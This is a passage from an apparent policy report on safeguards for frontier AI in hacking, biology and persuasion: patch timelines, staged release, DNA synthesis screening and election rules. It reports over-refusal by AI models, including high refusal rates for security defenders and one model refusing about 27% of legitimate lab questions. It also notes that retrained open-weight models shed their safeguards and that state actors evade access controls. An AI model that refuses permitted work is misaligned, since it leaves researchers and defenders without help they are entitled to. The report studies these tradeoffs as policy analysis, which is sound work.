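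A program also can't easily judge how serious a flaw is, because that depends on how people use the software. By late May, reviewers had examined 1,752 reported open-source flaws that Mythos Preview rated as serious. They confirmed 90.6% as real but only 62.4% as serious. Similarly, Garrity found that among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude called 91.5% serious and the maintainers 51.3%. The models were better at identifying real flaws, which they could test for themselves, than at judging how serious those flaws were, as one would expect from the verifiability argument.

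### Why installing repairs is slow

Somebody has to review and report a flaw, then write and release a repair, and each organisation that uses the software has to install the repair before it is protected. Anthropic says a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to repair on average. That average probably covers only the flaws that maintainers had repaired, since most were still unrepaired.

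The next table adds up an assumed four weeks for review and reporting, Anthropic's two weeks for the repair, and the wait until an organisation next installs updates. For comparison, a head start of four to seven months is about 17 to 30 weeks.

| Updates installed | Average time from discovery | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 8 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Quarterly | 12 to 13 weeks | 19 weeks |
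| Yearly | 32 weeks | 58 weeks |

An organisation that updates monthly is protected in time even if the lag is short, but one that updates yearly usually isn't. These figures assume someone finds the flaw on the first day of the head start, so a flaw found later leaves less time to update.

Many important organisations are slow to update their software. IAPS cites a 2024 survey of 150 organisations with industrial control systems, in which only 15% installed security updates at least monthly. Almost half said they lacked staff or expertise, and a similar share worried about downtime. A water company can't simply restart its pumps to see whether an update works, and the maker of an old control system may no longer provide updates.

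Attackers now exploit flaws much sooner after they are disclosed. According to IAPS, the average time from disclosure to exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours by April 2026. This average covers only flaws with known exploits, so it doesn't describe the typical flaw. Still, faster exploitation means that publishing a repair can put slow organisations in more danger until they install it.

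Companies can fix their own code faster. Customers of Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code and suggests repairs, used the weaker Claude Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 flaws in the tool's first three weeks. Anthropic attributes this speed largely to customers not having to go through volunteer maintainers, some of whom had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. More reviewers and maintainers might therefore help open-source software more than a model that is better at finding flaws.

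### Objections to staged release

In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, Schneier doubts that restricting one model achieves much when others are about as good. GPT-5.5, which AISI had found comparable, was already available to the public, and the company Aisle had reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models. He also suspects that Anthropic lacked the computing power for a general release and made "a virtue out of necessity".

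One reply to Schneier is that reproducing a published discovery may be easier than making it, because the researchers know there is something to find. On Epoch AI's index, Mythos Preview was also further ahead of the trend than GPT-5.5 was, though the difference was uncertain. But Schneier's objection still weakens the case for secrecy. Much of Glasswing's benefit came from free use of the model and organised repair work, which Anthropic could have provided while releasing the model to everyone. Schneier cites Mozilla's 271 repairs as a lasting gain and expects AI to favour defenders eventually, after a more dangerous period.

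IAPS objects that vetted access favours large technology companies. It found no sign that the first Glasswing partners included major makers of industrial control systems such as Siemens, and noted that independent researchers could hardly afford Mythos Preview. Anthropic and OpenAI have since widened access. OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access over six months for groups such as local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers.

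Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes another way to include smaller organisations. Security products can run Mythos 5 in the background and give the customer only a result, such as an alert or a suggested repair. The customer can't tell the model to write an exploit, so Anthropic doesn't have to trust each customer as much. Anthropic also set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security, but the credits save volunteers time only if somebody uses them to do the volunteers' work.

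Safeguards also hinder legitimate security work. The Frontier Model Forum points out that finding a weakness is useful to both attackers and defenders, so a classifier often can't infer someone's purpose from the request. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have had high refusal rates from the leading models.

False alarms are hard to avoid when misuse is rare. Anthropic said Fable 5's classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Suppose they intervene in exactly 5% and, to use an invented figure, one session in a thousand is malicious. Even if they catch every malicious session, 98% of the sessions they interrupt are harmless. Security professionals would see far more interruptions than the average user.

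Vetting reduces this problem only if it gives defenders access to the help they need. On OpenAI's test of advanced security requests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% for ordinary users and 2.0% for Daybreak Blue users. The specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Daybreak Red, completed 95%. Blue is meant for more common tasks, such as reviewing code and responding to attacks, so the 2.0% may understate its usefulness. But a researcher trying to prove that a flaw is exploitable would need access to Red.

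None of these safeguards survive in a model that anyone can download and retrain. Staged release can't prevent this, and its supporters mostly claim only that it gives defenders more time. When K3.1 Pro's weights came out in November, attackers couldn't use it to exploit the flaws Mozilla had already repaired, at least on computers with an updated Firefox. But most of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported were still unrepaired, as far as Anthropic knew.

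## Safeguards when evidence arrives slowly: biology and persuasion

Developers can measure much of a model's hacking skill within days, before they decide how to release it. In biology and persuasion, good evidence may arrive only after newer models have replaced the ones tested. If these skills also grow more slowly, adding safeguards later might seem reasonable.

### The case for waiting and the case against

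Safeguards have immediate drawbacks. Filters block some legitimate scientists, because a question about a dangerous virus may come from someone developing a vaccine. GPT-6 Astra refused about 27% of the questions on one test of practical laboratory knowledge.

Waiting also brings better evidence. The Active Site trial found that AI had no significant effect on the laboratory work novices completed, although written tests had suggested it would help them a great deal. A company that had waited for this result could have refused fewer requests from researchers, apparently at little risk.

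The main argument against waiting is how bad the worst outcome could be. After seeing the trial's results, forecasters still gave a median chance of 0.2% that people would cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Counting only the money, that is an expected loss of $2 billion. A safeguard that removed one-twentieth of the risk would be worth about $100 million a year. The forecast includes laboratory accidents and attacks without AI, so safeguards on models could prevent only part of the loss. Preventing even a small part would still justify considerable expense.

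Expert opinion also favours acting early, though it is weaker evidence. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) cites a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought AI already meaningfully increased the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or would within two to three years. But most experts overestimated how much AI would help novices in the Active Site trial.

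Slow growth gives developers more time on average, but it makes it harder to predict when a skill will become dangerous. Suppose researchers can tell only that a skill is within a factor of two of a dangerous level. That uncertainty could shift the date by up to five months if the skill doubles every five months, but by up to two years if it doubles every two years. A developer that waits for clear evidence could easily add safeguards too late, especially if they take months to build.

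### Trials that take longer than a model release

Luca Righetti, who helped run the Active Site trial, writes in his post for METR that AI companies typically have a few days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The trial took more than a year, including preparation, and companies launched four new frontier models during the study.

Slow evidence mattered less when models did worse than experts on written biology tests, because a low score was enough to rule out most of the danger. Developers now need slower studies to interpret high scores, which can't show that a model is dangerous.

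Righetti doesn't think a trial for every release is feasible. He proposes running one about every six months and testing several models in it. Developers would keep using quick tests for each new model, and the trials would show how well those tests predict how much a model really helps people in a laboratory.

He considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money. The trial's $1.9 million cost is comparable to that of well-known biology benchmarks, two of which cost an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million. Most of the expense is fixed, so letting participants use one more model adds little. But measuring each model's effect separately would cost more, because each would need its own group of participants.

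Even regular trials would produce somewhat old evidence. If each trial ran for two months and took another two to analyse, the latest result would always be for models that participants had started using four to ten months earlier. Righetti accepts this delay only where a company can reverse its decision, such as by tightening the filters on a model that runs on its own servers. Nobody can do that for an open-weight model after its release. Since SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models in biology, an open-weight model could match the tested one before the trial's results came out.

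Righetti therefore wants companies to have safeguards ready before a trial shows they are needed. He distinguishes the date when a company should start building them from the date when they must work reliably. Recent filters for biological and chemical weapons probably took teams of engineers months to develop. Using filters early lets a company find their weaknesses and block fewer harmless questions, which also hinders scientific research less.

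A company can build and test a filter while the evidence is still uncertain, then adjust how strict it is as results arrive, which is a good answer to much of the case for waiting. It should decide beforehand which results would lead to stricter limits, because a company with a release planned for next week has a reason to interpret an ambiguous result favourably.

### A gradual rise with no clear line

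SecureBio argues that models will probably become dangerous in biology by gradually helping people more, without crossing a single clear threshold. A model may get better at finding mistakes in a procedure, then at redesigning a protein, while its user still has to obtain materials and do the physical work.

Trials of the present size are poor at detecting a gradual rise. Righetti gives an increase of 15 percentage points as an example of a result that would matter for policy. If 6.6% of people finish the core tasks without AI, a trial would need about 85 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting that increase. Active Site had 76 and 77, so a slightly larger trial could detect a jump that large. Detecting an increase of 5 points would take roughly 500 people per group. At Active Site's size, that means pooling six or seven trials, which would take more than three years at Righetti's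 pace. By then, the earliest models tested would be long out of date.

Quick tests therefore have to provide the evidence between trials, and SecureBio's proposals are largely about making those tests trustworthy. Some companies already let outsiders test their models, but the companies often decide what the testers may examine and have no obligation to act on the findings. SecureBio wants the US government to require an independent biological evaluation of every model it buys or uses. Developers that submitted to testing and dealt with the risks would get some protection from lawsuits.

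It also calls for standard tests, run with the same settings each time so that scores can be compared across models and over time. One existing test, BioTIER, measures whether a model refuses dangerous requests, even when they are disguised, while still answering harmless ones. Virginia has ordered a study of a voluntary scheme in which expert bodies would check AI systems and award a seal of approval.

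Lastly, SecureBio proposes that companies should not give unverified users advanced biological abilities by default. A national standard would replace each company's own rules on who gets access. This could reduce the harm to scientific research, because verified researchers could get help that the public could not.

Anthropic's experience shows why verifying users matters and how it can fail. Bettelheim and Owens report that between December and August the company disrupted five possible uses of its models that could have supported biological weapons development. Two involved research that enhances dangerous viruses. Such research can be legitimate, and Anthropic said it was difficult to determine intent. It did not regard the cases as evidence of an imminent threat, but said that state actors of concern "routinely evade our access controls". Confirming that a user works at a real laboratory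 won't prevent misuse by the laboratory itself.

SecureBio evaluates models for AI companies, so it would benefit from a rule requiring outside evaluation. Its proposals also leave important decisions open, including who would declare that a model had become too dangerous and what would happen next. Neither government purchasing rules nor verified access would do much about an open-weight model from abroad.

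### Screening orders for DNA

Some safeguards work regardless of which AI model someone uses. A person needs physical genetic material to make a virus from a digital sequence, and laboratories commonly order synthetic DNA from specialised companies. These suppliers can check the sequence for links to dangerous pathogens or toxins and confirm who the customer is. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) calls synthesis the key point for intercepting misuse.

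Screening is useful even if forecasts of AI progress turn out to be wrong. A supplier that refuses a dangerous order stops a novice with a chatbot, an expert without one, and someone using an open-weight model with its refusals removed. Screening will already be in place if AI's biological skill grows quickly, and it still protects against people who never needed AI if that skill grows slowly.

Mehta and Hopkins warn that AI tools make it easier to generate sequences that evade screening based on fixed lists, so screening still has to keep up with AI in this respect. This problem is narrower than predicting biological ability as a whole, and it is easier to test, because a screening program either flags a test sequence or misses it. People who work on screening can therefore get the fast feedback that most of biology lacks.

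*Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026) cites a British analysis that found about £3.50 of security benefit for every £1 spent on screening. Any such figure depends on an uncertain estimate of how likely an attack is. The costs are better known, and free screening software has reduced them.

The United States has just strengthened its rules on synthetic DNA. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that the policy of 5 November 2026 takes full effect in October 2027. From then, people with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesisers (machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory) only from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units that make up DNA), verify customers and report suspicious orders. New benchtop machines must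 run only jobs that an approved screening program has authorised. Violators can lose their funding and become ineligible for up to five years.

| Place | Present rule | Main gap | What may follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Mandatory for federally funded buyers, in stages until October 2027 | Private buyers | Two bipartisan bills in Congress |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary guidance since October 2024 | No enforcement | Legislation under consideration |
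| European Union | No EU-wide screening requirement | Uneven practice among suppliers | Proposed Biotech Act, with adoption expected in 2027 |

The gap in the US policy is substantial. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that 25% of US human pathogen research has no federal funding. An attacker is also unlikely to seek federal funding. The policy doesn't require suppliers to screen all their customers, though many may do so for convenience.

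*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report, quotes several American experts on the new US rules on synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that the standards agency NIST would have enough money to enforce it. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the rules leave out the many benchtop machines already in use.

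The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* covers everyone who sells or uses synthetic DNA in the UK, but it is not binding. Ministers were considering a legal requirement in August, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026). Mehta and Hopkins report that the EU proposal would cover all suppliers and allow fines of up to 5% of annual global revenue. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares such a mandate with voluntary guidance and with conditions on EU research funding.

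Industry is unusually supportive of mandatory DNA synthesis screening. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June 2026 calling for it in the United States, as did leaders of American DNA manufacturers. AI companies have an interest in safeguards that other companies have to run, but the manufacturers would bear the costs of screening themselves.

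A mandate would still leave gaps. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets targets for 2030: more than 80% of suppliers should screen orders, and 90% should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second figure applies only to suppliers that screen, about 72% of all suppliers would stop a dangerous order. Someone who could keep trying without consequences would probably find a gap eventually, much as a hacker can by repeatedly testing a private copy of a program. Reporting refused orders therefore matters, because a refusal can then lead to an investigation of the buyer.

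Preparing for outbreaks is another safeguard that doesn't depend on the forecast, and it would help whether an outbreak was natural or deliberate. Gronvall wants more spending on vaccines and hospitals. In October Britain announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, with up to £300 million from the government and companies, to improve the country's resilience to biological threats (Cabinet Office, *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, 2026).

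### Countermeasures to AI persuasion

Persuasion has no equivalent of screening DNA orders. Existing safeguards are mostly rules requiring people to disclose their use of AI, restrictions on particular kinds of political message, and efforts to detect organised deception. There is little evidence on whether they reduce persuasion, partly because changes in opinion are hard to measure.

Disclosure is one of the most common approaches. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires telling people when they are dealing with an AI system and labeling deepfakes. People have a right to know this, but knowing it may not make them much harder to persuade. The chatbots in Lin and colleagues' experiments shifted participants' opinions even though participants knew the chatbots' aim. In Velez and colleagues' study, open persuasion worked far better than hidden persuasion, although the open chatbot also argued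 at much greater length. Neither study tested labels directly, which would require showing people the same message with and without a label.

Regulators can enforce election rules without measuring opinion. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission treats AI-generated voices in automated calls as artificial voices, so callers generally need the recipient's consent. An investigator has to establish who made the call and how, but not whether it changed a vote. Successful enforcement therefore provides little evidence of how much influence the rule prevented.

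Social media platforms search for networks of accounts that pretend to be independent. They can count the accounts they remove, but not the ones they miss. AI companies face the same problem when they report on influence campaigns that used their models. Their reports describe how some campaigns work and help other companies recognise them, but can't show what share of campaigns the company caught. The company also has nothing to find when a campaign runs an open-weight model on its own computers. OpenAI's restrictions on political campaigning have the same limit.

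The best barrier to strengthen is probably the difficulty of reaching an audience. CSIS points out that propaganda needs an audience, which AI doesn't supply. A campaign also has to keep reaching the same people, because the effect of a single conversation fades. Removing fake accounts and checking who pays for political advertising can interrupt a campaign regardless of which model wrote its messages.

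Developers can also test a model's honesty more easily than its influence, because they can check the accuracy of its claims without waiting to see whether changes in people's opinions last. The training that Wei, Desai and colleagues used to reduce invented evidence made their models somewhat less persuasive, which most users would presumably accept. This training doesn't protect against accurate but one-sided arguments.

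Fraud needs different safeguards, because one successful message can be enough to cause harm. Email filters can block some messages, and logins that require more than a password make a stolen password less useful. A bank can hold an unusual payment to a new recipient while it checks with the customer. Companies can test these defences with harmless phishing emails and get results within days, so they have less reason to wait for evidence about fraud than about political persuasion.

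### How often to test and what should trigger action

CSIS recommends repeating tests of dangerous abilities, reassessing a model whenever its performance changes materially, and aiming each safeguard at the barrier that AI is weakening. The table applies this advice to the three domains. The entries are judgements based on how quickly evidence arrives and how severe the harm could be. Persuasion has two rows because clicks and payments give much faster feedback than political opinions.

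| Domain | How often to test | What triggers action | Barrier to strengthen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Every new model before release, and after major updates | Working exploits for well-protected software, or control of a defended test network | Fast repair and installation of updates, helped by early access for defenders |
| Biology | Quick tests for every new model, and a laboratory trial about every six months | Basic safeguards once developers can't rule out serious help; stricter ones if a trial exceeds a level set in advance | DNA screening for all buyers, and verified access to advanced help |
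| Persuasion: politics | Once or twice a year, with follow-up surveys months later | Effects that last for months, or evidence of a covert campaign reaching a large audience | Access to an audience through fake accounts and undisclosed advertising |
| Persuasion: fraud | Every major new model, using harmless emails in security training | AI-written messages matching skilled people in large trials, or a sharp rise in losses | Email filters, stronger logins and checks on unusual payments |
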